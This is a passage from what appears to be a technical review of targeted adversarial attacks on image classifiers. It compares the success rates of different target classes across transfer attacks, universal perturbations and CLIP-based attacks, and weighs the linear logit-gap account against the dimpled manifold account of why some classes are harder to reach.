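
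### Adding and removing labels

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' datasets show no clear effect of the number of classes. At 64 pixels, targeted attacks needed 3.5 times the MSE of untargeted attacks with 10 classes, 3.8 times with 15 and 3.6 times with 30. The datasets also contain different pictures, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of classes.

Tian and colleagues came closer to a controlled test by deleting the "dog" class and retraining the network. They used 200 cat images that an attack had caused the original network to label as dogs. After retraining, the attack failed on 119 of them, and the other 81 were assigned to a different wrong class. Removing the most common wrong label protected many of the images, but for the rest, the attack could still reach another class within its perturbation budget.

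Differences between source classes are also larger on datasets with more classes. In the same study, the gap in robust accuracy between the best and worst class was 6 points on MNIST, between 40 and 50 on several datasets including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and up to 80 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 and ImageNet figures come from random samples of 12 classes, so the gap across all classes may be larger.

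The robust accuracy of the single worst class is harder to measure when a dataset has more classes, because each class tends to have fewer test images. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class and TinyImageNet has 50, so one TinyImageNet image changes its class's robust accuracy by two percentage points. For this reason, and because the worst classes score so low, *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) reports robust accuracy for the worst tenth of the classes on these two datasets instead of the single worst one.

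## Attacks built on another model, and universal perturbations

An attacker who cannot see inside the network they want to fool, the victim, can compute the perturbation on a different network, the surrogate, and hope that it works on both. Untargeted attacks often transfer, but targeted attacks rarely do without special effort. In *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) ran a standard gradient attack on a VGG19 network trained on ImageNet, and the attack reached the target class on 95.67% of images. When they tried the altered images on four other ImageNet networks, success fell to between 0.20% and 0.31%, compared with 0.1% for picking one of the thousand labels at random.

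Gradient attacks computed directly on those four networks would probably have succeeded, so a low transfer rate mainly reflects how little the surrogate and the victim have in common for that target.

### Directions that networks share

A simplified example shows how an easy target can become a hard one. Near a given photograph, suppose the target's logit gains on its strongest rival fastest along a direction *a* in the surrogate and *b* in the victim, both of length 1. Let *a* = *s* + *u* and *b* = *s* + *v*, where *s* is the part the two networks share, *u* and *v* are peculiar to each network, and all three are at right angles. If *s* has length 0.1, each unit of distance has these effects:

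| Direction of the perturbation | Gain on the surrogate | Gain on the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Along *a* | 1 | 0.01 |
| Along *s* | 0.1 | 0.1 |

An attacker who only wants to fool the surrogate moves along *a*. Moving along *s* works ten times better against the victim, but fooling the surrogate that way takes a perturbation ten times as large as along *a*. A class whose shared part is small can therefore be easy to target with full access but hard to target through transfer. The same reasoning applies to a universal perturbation if *a* and *b* belong to two photographs instead of two networks.

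An untargeted attack is easier than a targeted one because it only has to weaken the evidence for the correct class. Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) report in *Everywhere Attack* that different networks tend to use the same parts of an image to recognise its true class, but very different parts when they respond to the target class. In one example, an attack computed on VGG16 put marmoset features in the lower part of a flower crown, while ResNet-50 relied on the lower right of the picture to detect a marmoset.

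Zeng and colleagues therefore attacked many regions of the image at once. With VGG16 as the surrogate, its attention then covered 65% of ResNet-50's attention area, up from 38%. The average success rate of a basic attack from VGG16 on four other networks rose from 0.2% to 10.2%. Differences in attention thus explain some of the failures, but most of these attacks still failed.

Perturbations that transfer well also tend to resemble the target. In *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022) stretched perturbations made by their own method to the full brightness range and showed them to classifiers without an underlying photograph. The classifiers, including networks not used to make the perturbations, gave them the target label with high confidence. Perturbations from an ordinary gradient attack behaved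 like noise.

### Longer searches and better surrogates

Some of the early pessimism about targeted transfer arose because studies ran the attacks for too few steps. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2021), in *On Success and Simplicity*, pointed out that earlier studies had usually allowed 20 steps or fewer, which is enough for untargeted attacks, but targeted attacks take far longer to reach their best transfer rate.

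Zhao and colleagues also identified a problem with the usual loss, cross-entropy, which is −log *p* for a target with probability *p*. Its slope with respect to the target's logit is *p* − 1. Once the surrogate gives the target a probability of 0.99, the slope is a hundredth of what it was near the start, so the attack almost stops. This can be too early, because the victim's boundary may be further away. They instead used the target's logit, whose slope is constant. Randomly resizing and padding the image at each step also helped by keeping the perturbation from fitting the surrogate too closely.

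Naseer and colleagues trained a second network to alter photographs so that their features matched those of real photographs of the target class. Attacks developed on VGG19 succeeded against a wide ResNet 32.63% of the time, about 16 times as often as gradient attacks on individual images.

By 2025, targeted attacks often transferred between some pairs of networks. Zeng and colleagues ran the logit attack with random targets and an L∞ budget of 16/255. Images crafted on ResNet-50 reached the target class 70.0% of the time on DenseNet-121 and 61.9% on VGG16, but only 13.4% on Swin, a vision transformer, and 9.1% on Inception-v3. Attacking many regions at once raised these rates to 78.5%, 69.3%, 28.8% and 22.3%. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the average success rate across the victim models was only 2.1%, or 8.4% when many regions were attacked.

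When Zeng and colleagues replaced the random target with each image's least likely label, the logit attack's average success rate from ResNet-50 fell from 38.6% to 25.8%. As in Carlini and Wagner's worst case, the target in this test depends on the image, so the result does not identify any one class as hard to reach.

### What averages over targets hide

Each of these transfer rates combines results for several target classes. Naseer and colleagues averaged over 10 or 100 targets. Zeng and colleagues used 1,000 images and drew targets from 1,000 labels, so most labels came up once or not at all, too few times to estimate a rate for each label. Yang and colleagues averaged over eight targets and reached 51.1% against six networks. When they divided the thousand ImageNet classes among about 10 to 20 generators, the average was 29.1%. The drop may be partly because each generator had to handle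 many more classes, and partly because of which eight classes were chosen originally.

Averages like these can easily hide one unreachable target, so finding hard targets requires separate rates.

### Class-by-class results with CLIP

*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports such rates for five targets on each of three datasets. Its attack, UnivIntruder, uses CLIP as its only surrogate. CLIP learned to match images with captions, so it can compare an image with any label given in words. For each target, UnivIntruder finds one perturbation that moves CLIP's representations of many photographs towards the target's name and away from the other classes' names. It does not use the attacked models or their training images to find the perturbation.

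The L∞ budget was 32/255, four times the 8/255 used in most studies of adversarial training, and people could usually see the perturbation. The table gives success rates in percent on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, averaged over several networks of each type. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, and the others are convolutional networks.

| Target | ResNet | VGG | MobileNet | ShuffleNet | RepVGG | ViT | Swin |
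|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | | | |
| Car | 95.0 | 94.8 | 94.5 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 98.9 | 96.9 |
| Cat | 94.9 | 94.5 | 97.4 | 92.9 | 98.4 | 98.5 | 97.7 |
| Dog | 93.4 | 84.1 | 85.8 | 80.7 | 93.3 | 98.2 | 94.9 |
| Horse | 90.9 | 80.9 | 90.2 | 90.4 | 89.5 | 96.1 | 95.9 |
| Truck | 99.6 | 97.5 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 99.5 | 97.7 | 96.0 |
| **CIFAR-100** | | | | | | | |
| Bicycle | 95.3 | 90.9 | 95.6 | 85.0 | 94.8 | 97.4 | 96.2 |
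| Cup | 65.3 | 75.8 | 79.9 | 63.7 | 71.7 | 97.9 | 96.3 |
| Motorcycle | 82.4 | 87.1 | 83.9 | 80.5 | 88.7 | 90.2 | 92.5 |
| Road | 14.6 | 26.5 | 15.5 | 21.2 | 25.6 | 93.1 | 87.1 |
| Tiger | 87.0 | 80.5 | 91.5 | 83.6 | 90.4 | 95.2 | 95.2 |

On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time for every target class on every type of network. In a separate test, the average success rate for ship was 96.5%, although ship is a hard target for the one-pixel and scratch attacks. On CIFAR-100, the attack on the ResNets succeeded on 95.3% of images when the target was "bicycle" but only 14.6% when it was "road". The average for road across all seven network types is 40.5%, but the rate is about 21% for the convolutional networks and 90% for the transformers.

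Xu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that networks recognise some classes by features that are hard to imitate with a small perturbation, such as colours or low-frequency features (gradual changes over large areas). This is a plausible explanation for the difficulty of targeting road on the convolutional networks. But the same perturbation made the ViTs classify images as road 93.1% of the time, so it must have contained enough of the features those networks use to recognise roads. The difficulty seems to come more from a mismatch between the features that CLIP and the convolutional networks use than from roads themselves.

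The surrogate was itself a vision transformer, which may have helped on ViT and Swin. These victims had also started from pretrained weights and were much more accurate on CIFAR-100 than the convolutional networks (91% to 94%, against 70% to 77%), so the comparison cannot separate architecture from training. On ImageNet, the transformers were harder to fool than most of the others:

| Target | ResNet | VGG | MobileNet | ShuffleNet | DenseNet | ViT | Swin |
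|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hen | 77.2 | 65.8 | 85.1 | 75.4 | 80.1 | 63.4 | 40.8 |
| Labrador retriever | 38.8 | 17.1 | 24.9 | 20.1 | 22.9 | 18.6 | 18.3 |
| Amphibious vehicle | 75.1 | 72.0 | 72.8 | 63.3 | 80.2 | 39.5 | 47.7 |
| Jeans | 75.4 | 85.2 | 74.1 | 41.5 | 88.9 | 44.5 | 59.6 |
| Sombrero | 79.2 | 83.0 | 71.4 | 56.7 | 88.2 | 59.0 | 45.8 |

Labrador was the hardest of the five target classes to reach for all seven types of network. On CIFAR-100, road was the hardest for every type except ViT, for which it was motorcycle. On CIFAR-10, horse was the hardest for four types and dog for the other three.

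One likely reason for labrador's low rate is competition from similar labels. ImageNet has more than 110 breeds of dog, so a perturbation that looks like a dog may well make the classifier choose another breed. On average, labrador had the highest logit for 23.0% of images but was among the five highest for 63.4%. Hen showed a similar gap on Swin, where it came first for 40.8% of images and was in the top five for 99.7%. When Xu and colleagues made the perturbation resemble a hen without also steering it away from the other labels, success on the ResNets fell from 77.6% to 20.4%. But competition doesn't fully explain labrador's low rate, because its top-five rate was also the lowest of the five targets, and on VGG it was only 38.6%.

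The paper's main results use one target per dataset, always the class numbered 8, which is ship, bicycle and hen on these three. Bicycle and hen had the highest average success rates of the five targets tested on their datasets. Bicycle averaged 94% on CIFAR-100, where the average over all five targets was about 78%, and hen averaged 70% on ImageNet, where it was about 59%. Five targets are a small sample of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 or the 1,000 in ImageNet, so some untested classes may be harder to reach than road and labrador.

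The success rates depend heavily on the perturbation budget and on how the attacked network was trained. Halving the budget to 16/255 cut the average success rate for hen from 69.7% to 30.4%, though hen was still in the top five predictions for 68.0% of images. On 13 CIFAR-10 networks with defences based on adversarial training, the perturbation for ship succeeded only 14.7% to 30.4% of the time, even at 32/255.

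A class can also be a poor target because the surrogate model represents it badly. Xu and colleagues tried to make a face-recognition network identify photographs as particular celebrities. Using the celebrities' names as CLIP text labels worked badly, because CLIP had not learned to match the names to faces. When the attack used four photographs of each person instead of a name, its success rate rose above 90%.

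### Networks with no labels in common

If transfer depends on shared features, it should sometimes work even when the surrogate has no label for the target class. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have...*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) tested this. They combined ImageNet classes into 30 broader ones, split those into two sets of 15, and trained surrogates on one set and victims on the other.

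To choose a stand-in for each target, they recorded how the victims labelled ordinary images from the surrogates' classes. For example, victims often labelled lizards as snakes, so an attack targeting "snake" would push the image towards "lizard" on the surrogate. One version of the attack used the surrogate's final output, and another used its intermediate features. The perturbation budget was 16/255, and the rates are averages over six victims.

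| Target on the victim | Stand-in on the surrogate | Output attack | Feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (terrier or retriever) | Spaniel | 13.8% | 69.2% |
| Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 6.2% | 65.3% |
| Large vehicle | Boat | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Snake | Lizard | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Big cat | House cat | 11.3% | 54.1% |
| Beetle | Other insect | 8.1% | 32.0% |
| Beetle | Spider | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| Monkey | Weasel family | 4.5% | 13.7% |
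| Clothing | Musical instrument | 8.0% | 8.9% |

The feature attack made victim models classify images as "large vehicle" 65.3% of the time when it used small vehicles as the proxy class, but 2.1% of the time when it used boats. The target class cannot explain the lower rate, because the target, the victims and the budget were the same in both cases. The victims had often labelled ordinary images of boats as large vehicles, too, so Inkawhich and colleagues conclude that a strong match between two classes on ordinary images is not enough for a successful attack.

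The short search may partly explain the gap between the two versions. Both ran for only ten steps, and the output attack used cross-entropy, the combination that Zhao and colleagues criticise.

A label shared by both networks did not guarantee success either. In another experiment, the surrogates were ImageNet networks and the victims classified scenes. Both label sets included "shoe shop" and "barn", but the feature attack reached "shoe shop" 80.8% of the time and "barn" only 20.9%. It reached "campsite", which had no exact counterpart in ImageNet, 59.5% of the time with "mountain tent" as the stand-in.

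Success also depended on what the original image showed. When the target was snake, the success rate averaged 56.5% but ranged from 84% for pictures of monkeys to 32% for pictures of clothing. When the target was beetle, with other insects as the stand-in, the rate was 51% for terriers and 16% for fungi. No source class was best for every target. Inkawhich and colleagues attribute these differences to interactions, which they could not predict, between the features of the original image and those of the target.

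Many attacks that failed to transfer succeeded once the attacker could query the victim model. With mustelids (the weasel family) as the target class, the feature attack succeeded 24% of the time without queries during the attack. Using its result as the starting point for a search with up to 1,000 queries raised the success rate to 81%. The same search without that starting point succeeded 30% of the time.

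### Universal perturbations and dominant labels

UnivIntruder's perturbations have to work on many images as well as many networks. The original universal perturbations also had to work on many images, but they did not aim for a particular label. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a single change that made an ImageNet classifier mislabel most photographs. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), changes with a norm of at most 4% of the image's norm fooled leading classifiers on about 80% of images or more.

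The wrong labels were concentrated in a few classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from class *i* to class *j* whenever the perturbation gave most images of *i* the label *j*. Many arrows led to these few classes, which they called dominant labels, although nothing in the method had favoured them in advance.

They suggested that dominant labels have large regions in the space of images. This would fit the white-noise experiments, in which networks gave most random images one or a few labels. But a region can be close to many images without having a large volume. For example, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the set of images with no value above 0.99 is close to every image but takes up a tiny fraction of the space. Dominant labels may instead be the ones that many photographs reach when moved in the same direction.

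To find out whether the other labels can also be reached, an attacker has to target them. Most studies choose one target label for all images, although a single perturbation can also send different images to different chosen labels. On CIFAR-10, every class seems to work as a target. Hirano and Takemoto (2019), in *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations*, made a perturbation for each of the ten classes. Success was above 80% when the perturbation was about 5% as large as the images, and close to 100% when it was more than 10% as large. The perturbations seemed to contain the shapes of objects from the target class, as perturbations that transfer between networks do.

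*Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017) also covers all ten classes. Dog and ship looked harder to reach than the rest on a VGG-19, but not on the other two networks, and the paper concludes that success did not depend on the target. The main text of *You Only Query Once* gives only the mean over the classes. Its targeted attacks generally failed when the perturbation was built from small tiles, perhaps because a small tile cannot hold enough of the target's features.

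Evidence for ImageNet covers only a few labels. In *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (2020), success was 74.65% for hen and 76.75% for soccer ball, the two targets it illustrates, but averaged 66.57% for ten randomly chosen targets, so at least one of the ten was harder than both examples. *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) describes perturbations for chosen pairs of classes and reports that turning one kind of dog into another was easier than turning perfume into a padlock. A dog breed can be an easy target for pictures of dogs even if it is a hard one for pictures in general, as the labrador was in UnivIntruder's tests.

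Dominant labels interfered with targeted attacks in at least one field outside images. In *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications Deep Neural Networks*, Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022) attacked a network that identifies which of 24 modulation schemes (ways of encoding information in a radio wave) a signal uses. They tried every scheme as a target, but whichever they chose, universal perturbations mostly pushed signals into AM-DSB-SC, a form of amplitude modulation, and to a lesser extent into 128 QAM. Making a separate perturbation for each source class did not solve the problem.

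Perturbations computed separately for each signal reached the prescribed targets much more often, so many of the universal perturbations' failures came from requiring one perturbation to work on many signals. Success with the separate perturbations still varied between classes. Signals using BPSK were easier to move to another class than most, and 16 PSK was one of the easier targets. Sandler and colleagues built their universal perturbations by adding up perturbations for randomly chosen signals, and a different search method might have reached more of the 24 classes.

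## Measurements that explain why some classes are harder to reach

Success rates show which target classes an attack reached, but not why some were harder to reach than others. One explanation uses the logits and their gradients at the original image, which anyone with full access to the model can compute before running an attack.

### Logit gaps and gradients

Suppose the logits are linear in the pixels, so that *z*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ and *w*ᵢ is the gradient of class *i*'s logit. The image has source class *s*, and the target *j* trails it by the gap *z*ₛ − *z*ⱼ. A change δ narrows this gap by (*w*ⱼ − *w*ₛ) · δ. For a given length of δ, the gap narrows most when δ points along *w*ⱼ − *w*ₛ, and it then shrinks by ‖*w*ⱼ − *w*ₛ‖ per unit of distance. The smallest L2 change that brings *j* level with *s* therefore has length

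(*z*ₛ − *z*ⱼ) / ‖*w*ⱼ − *w*ₛ‖.

The numerator is how far behind the target is, and the denominator is how fast it can catch up. Unlike the hardness measure for the saliency-map attack, this ratio needs only one gradient per class. Here it is for a classifier with two input numbers and three classes, at an image labelled A:

| Class | Logit | Weights | Gap | Norm of the difference | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
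| A | 5 | (0, 0) | – | – | – |
| B | 3 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | (0, 4) | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Class C has the lowest logit but is half as far away as class B, because its logit rises four times as fast. Ranking the targets by logit would therefore not rank them correctly by distance.

The ratio is only a lower bound on the distance to the target's region, because *j* must beat every other class as well as *s*. If we add a class D with logit 4 and weights (1, 1), moving by (2, 0) still brings B's logit level with A's at 5, but it raises D's to 6. For B to match D too, the second input number has to fall by 1, so the shortest change is (2, −1), with length 2.24. If D's weights were (3, 0) instead, B could never win, yet its ratio would still be 2. The limits on pixel values can also make the true distance longer.

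On a neural network, the ratio is an estimate, not a strict bound, because the gradients change as the attacker changes the image. The ratio also depends on the norm. Under L∞, the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of *w*ⱼ − *w*ₛ, because the attacker can change every pixel by the full budget.

### Choosing targets by the ratio

*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) used the ratio to choose which classes to attack. The paper compared its method, MALT, with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. AutoAttack's targeted attacks try only the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, because trying all 999 on every ImageNet photograph would take too long. MALT computes the ratio for the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits and attacks the nine with the smallest ratios.

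The tests used networks trained to resist attacks, with L∞ budgets of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-100. On five ImageNet networks, MALT lowered robust accuracy by 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points more than AutoAttack did, which is one to three images out of 5,000. On four CIFAR-100 networks, the difference was zero to seven images out of 10,000. MALT was also about five times faster than AutoAttack on ImageNet and 3.4 to 3.9 times faster on CIFAR-100. Melamed and colleagues report that MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did.

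This comparison does not isolate the effect of the ordering, because AutoAttack also includes attacks that don't use a fixed list of targets. A closer comparison used the same attack on one ImageNet network with both orderings. A larger share of successes landed on the first-ranked target when targets were ranked by the ratio than when they were ranked by the logits.

MALT succeeded on two ImageNet photographs where AutoAttack failed, reaching classes ranked 18th and 52nd by logit. An attacker who tried only the top nine classes would have missed both. Considering classes beyond the top 100 seems to add little, though, because robust accuracy on one network stayed at 59.84% when Melamed and colleagues computed the ratio for all the wrong classes instead of the top 100. The choice of attack mattered more. Using FAB instead, while still choosing targets by the ratio, gave a robust accuracy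 of 60.64%, which is worse for the attacker than AutoAttack's 59.90%.

The ratio can predict distances only if the gradients stay roughly constant within the budget. On one ImageNet and one CIFAR-100 network, the gradients changed very little when the image moved in a random direction. When the image moved along the gradient, as it does in an attack, the changes were small at each step but added up. Even so, the logits during attacks stayed close to the straight lines that the starting gradients predicted.

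The photograph whose successful target ranked 52nd was an exception, because its logits curved more. Melamed and colleagues suggest that networks are less linear in directions that lead to hard-to-find adversarial examples. If so, the ratio is least reliable for the targets that are hardest to reach.

They also prove that two-layer networks trained on data in a flat subspace are close to linear in one respect. When an input moves perpendicular to the subspace, the perpendicular part of the gradient changes little relative to its own size. The theorem covers networks with a single output that separates two classes, so it does not show that the order of several target classes stays the same as the input moves.

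### Directions that belong to a class

The ratio treats each image separately. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, looked for directions in the input space that affect a particular class in the same way for every image. For each class *j*, they took images with other labels, moved each one to the boundary with *j*, and measured how the boundary curved there. They averaged these measurements over the images to get a list of directions, ordered by the boundary's curvature along them, from most positive through flat to most negative.

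Moving images far enough along a positively curved direction, forwards or backwards, tended to give them the label *j*. Moving images of *j* along a negatively curved direction took them out of the class, and moving along a flat direction had almost no effect. In one CIFAR-10 network, a positively curved direction for "frog" looked like a pattern of scattered gashes. Adding this pattern to an image of a bird, or subtracting it, changed the label to "frog".

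The curve of a class's logit against the amount of the pattern had nearly the same shape for most images and differed only in height. The height affects the gap in the ratio, and the shape determines how fast the target closes that gap. A class whose curves rise steeply would be an easy target from most images, which could explain why some columns of a source-target matrix have high success rates throughout. But the population plots show only one randomly selected target class per network, so they don't provide the comparison between classes needed to test this explanation.

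Many of these curves are roughly symmetrical, with the logit rising whether the attacker adds or subtracts the pattern. The slope is therefore close to zero in an image with almost none of the pattern, and the ratio used in the linear estimate can make the class look further away than it is.

Jetley and colleagues found that networks use the most curved directions to classify ordinary images. Networks could classify images well when the researchers kept only the part of each image that lay along relatively few of these directions. The flattest directions were far less useful. Several kinds of attack also concentrated their perturbations in the same curved directions.

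A defender who removed the directions that lead to "frog" would therefore probably make real frogs harder to recognise. An experiment with blurred images shows a similar trade-off. Blurring ImageNet photographs by shrinking them from 227 to 100 pixels and enlarging them again cut AlexNet's accuracy from 57.75% to 48.10%. It also cut the share of images whose label was changed by perturbations computed without the blurring, from 100% to 41.65%. Making the perturbations ten times as large raised that share to 88.30%.

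### Classes that lie in between

In the example with class D, a third class lay between the source and the target. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026), a study of how to undo attacks, provides some evidence that this also happens on real networks. The researchers attacked each adversarial image a second time, without choosing a target, until its label changed, and then checked whether the original label had come back.

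In the targeted tests, the first attack aimed for the labels that the network ranked second to fifth for each image. The table gives the average L2 distance of Carlini and Wagner's attack and the share of images that regained their original label after a second attack with DeepFool, an untargeted method that moves each image toward the nearest decision boundary.

| Rank of the target | Distance, MNIST | Distance, CIFAR-10 | Distance, ImageNet | Recovered, MNIST | Recovered, CIFAR-10 | Recovered, ImageNet |
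|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 1.42 | 0.161 | 0.160 | 99.5% | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| 3rd | 1.65 | 0.211 | 0.186 | 98.0% | 93.4% | 89.2% |
| 4th | 1.81 | 0.242 | 0.190 | 96.2% | 89.8% | 83.1% |
| 5th | 1.99 | 0.268 | 0.201 | 93.7% | 84.5% | 81.3% |

On average, lower-ranked targets were further away, although MALT found individual images where the order differed. The fifth-ranked target was 26% further away than the second on ImageNet and 66% further on CIFAR-10.

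The second attack also restored the original label less often for lower-ranked targets. Morimoto and colleagues suggest that the region reached by the first attack may not touch the source region, with other classes between them. Alternatively, the two regions may touch, but the second attack may move toward another class. In the four-class example, A and D both border B at the closest point of B's region, so a second attack could end up in either one. The success rates cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

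The study illustrates each explanation with a t-SNE plot, which reduces many dimensions to two and can show regions as separate when they touch in the original space. The adversarial images in the plots also came from the one-step fast gradient sign method, which moved images much further than Carlini and Wagner's attack and often left them where the original label was hard to recover. A more direct test would record the labels along the straight line from the adversarial image back to the original. An intermediate class did appear in the ten-step saliency-map attack described earlier, which changed the label from 1 to 4 and then to 8.

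### The dimpled manifold account

The ratio describes a boundary after training. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) tries to explain why training puts boundaries so close to the images. It assumes that natural images lie on or near a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. Training constrains only how the boundary separates images on this surface, so the network can place the boundary anywhere in the other directions.

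In the dimpled manifold account, the boundary between cats and guacamole is like a sheet that lies almost flat against the image surface, dipping slightly below the cats and rising slightly above the guacamole. The usual picture is a wall about halfway between the two groups of images. In the dimpled manifold account, an attack can move a cat image a tiny distance off the surface and through the sheet, without moving it towards real pictures of guacamole. The network then labels the image "guacamole", although it still looks like a cat.

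Shamir and colleagues argue that such a boundary is easy to learn. A randomly placed boundary passes above the images in some areas and below them in others. Training pushes it past the images on the wrong side and leaves the rest alone. This gradually brings the boundary close to the surface and then forms the dimples. If the logits change quickly at right angles to the surface, shallow dimples are enough to separate neighbouring images.

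This differs from concentration of measure, which puts most points close to large regions however the network was trained, though the two can overlap. When Shamir and colleagues tracked a ResNet-50 during training on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary was already small before training began. It fell quickly in the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated.

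They saw the dimples directly only in small artificial examples. They placed two classes of points on a line inside a square, or on a plane inside a cube, and trained a two-layer network to separate them. The network's decision boundary first moved close to the line or plane, then formed dimples as it bent around the points.

They tested on real images whether attacks move at right angles to the image surface. To estimate the surface near each image, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. They measured how much of each adversarial perturbation lay along the surface, then repeated the attack while allowing it to move only along the surface.

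| Measurement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the input space | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Dimensions of the estimated surface | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Length of a random change divided by its part along the surface | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Same ratio for adversarial perturbations | 3.7 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Distance for attacks along the surface divided by unrestricted distance | 3.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 |

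The adversarial perturbations were nearly perpendicular to the surface, at roughly 74 to 80 degrees. But almost any direction is nearly perpendicular to it, because the surface spans few of the available dimensions. The perturbations were closer to perpendicular than random ones only on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST they were clearly further from perpendicular than random ones.

The last row shows that attacks that stayed on the image surface had to go several times as far, but this can be explained without dimples. A linear classifier with a flat boundary tilted almost parallel to the surface would give almost the same result. If only 1/*R* of the best direction's length lies along the surface, an attack confined to the surface closes the gap *R* times more slowly, so it has to go *R* times as far. The fourth row of the table therefore implies factors of 3.7, 5.6 and 5.5, which are very close to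 the measured ones.

The estimate of the surface is also imprecise. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder was trained only on aeroplanes and cars, and the ImageNet one only on goldfish and white sharks. For CIFAR-10, the paper reports an average L2 distance of 7.88 between an image and its reconstruction, but the mean squared error it reports would imply a distance of about 0.55. Both are larger than the distance of about 0.3 that an unrestricted attack needed.

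Other researchers had already questioned the premise that adversarial examples lie off the image surface. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) says there was no evidence for it. It cites an experiment on artificial data in which even a small test error meant that most correctly classified points were close to a misclassified one. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) notes that adversarial examples also exist on the surface and that earlier work treated them as ordinary generalisation errors. The dimpled account can allow for these on-surface examples if they are further from the original image, as they were in the restricted attacks.

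Shamir and colleagues also use this account to explain a surprising experimental result. Researchers altered CIFAR-10 images so that a network mistook birds for cats, cats for deer and so on, and trained a second network on the altered images with those wrong labels. The second network still labelled many ordinary cats correctly. According to Shamir and colleagues, the altered birds lie on the "cat" side of the first network's boundary, so training on them recreates much the same boundary. Another explanation is that the perturbations contain patterns that help to identify cats but that people don't notice. That would fit Jetley and colleagues' finding that attacks and classification use the same directions. Shamir and colleagues regard the two explanations as compatible.

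### What the accounts predict for a chosen target

In his talk *A New Theory of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir presented the dimpled manifold model as an explanation of why almost any cat image has close neighbours that a network labels as any other class the attacker wants. But the paper works out the theory only for two classes. Its only remark on more than two classes is that each pair has its own boundary, and that the "up" and "down" directions at one boundary are roughly perpendicular to those at any other.

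If the directions from a source class to its targets are perpendicular to each other, moving towards one target leaves the gaps to the others unchanged, as in the first example with A, B and C. No other class is then reached first, and the ratio gives the exact distance. This cannot hold for every source class, because at any one image the three gradient differences among three classes form the sides of a triangle, which has at most one right angle.

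The linear account gives a ratio for every source-target pair, so a researcher could compare the ratios with the measured L2 distances across a whole source-target matrix. MALT tested only the smallest ratios, and Morimoto and colleagues compared distances with logit ranks for only the four highest-ranked wrong labels. The dimpled account has no formula for the depth of a dimple, so researchers cannot use it to rank the targets in advance.

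The linear account allows attacks between two classes to be easier in one direction than the other. In a linear classifier, ‖*w*ⱼ − *w*ₛ‖ is the same in both directions, so any difference has to come from the logit gaps or from third classes. If ship images put "ship" ahead of "aeroplane" by 2, aeroplane images put "aeroplane" ahead by 6, and the norm is 4, the distances to the boundary are 0.5 and 1.5. Su and colleagues similarly suggested that images of one class may lie closer to the shared boundary. In the dimpled account's diagrams, the boundary passes equally far from the images of both classes, which would make attacks equally easy in both directions. Deeper dimples around one class would produce asymmetry, but the theory does not predict which class should have them.

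The accounts also differ on how much the results should depend on the network. The linear account uses each network's own gradients, so the hardest target can change after retraining. Shamir and colleagues argue that training usually puts the boundary in the same place, whatever the starting weights. If this were strictly true, the hardest target should stay the same and targeted attacks should transfer easily. But the hardest target varied between small networks, and standard targeted attacks rarely transferred, apparently because networks share too few of the features that lead to a given target. The evidence that the hardest target varies comes mostly from attacks that limited the number of changed pixels, so it is weaker evidence about L2 distances. Shamir and colleagues list transfer as the main problem their account leaves open.

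Under the linear account, similar classes are not necessarily easy targets for each other. A cat image usually gives "dog" a higher logit than "truck", so the gap to dog is smaller. But if the network recognises cats and dogs by similar features, their gradients are also similar, and the gap closes more slowly. For example, if dog has a gap of 2 and a gradient-difference norm of 1, and truck has a gap of 8 and a norm of 4, both targets are at distance 2. Which target is closer depends on the network, and measuring the gap and the norm for each pair of classes would show this.

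In the dimpled account, resemblance should matter little on an ordinary network, because attacks mostly move images off the image surface. The part of each perturbation along the surface sometimes resembled the target, for example by colouring the ground under an aeroplane blue when the target was "ship", but it produced only 2% to 8% of the change in the logits. Even so, the easiest pair for the scratch attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was dog to cat, two classes that look alike.

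Shamir and colleagues expect adversarial training to deepen the dimples without moving the boundary much along the surface. Attacks should then move more along the surface, so similar classes should become relatively easier targets. An adversarially trained network did mostly classify attacked cat images as other animals, but that experiment used an untargeted attack and did not measure the distance to each class. Testing the prediction would require measuring those distances on both an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one.

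## What searches in a few dimensions can and cannot show

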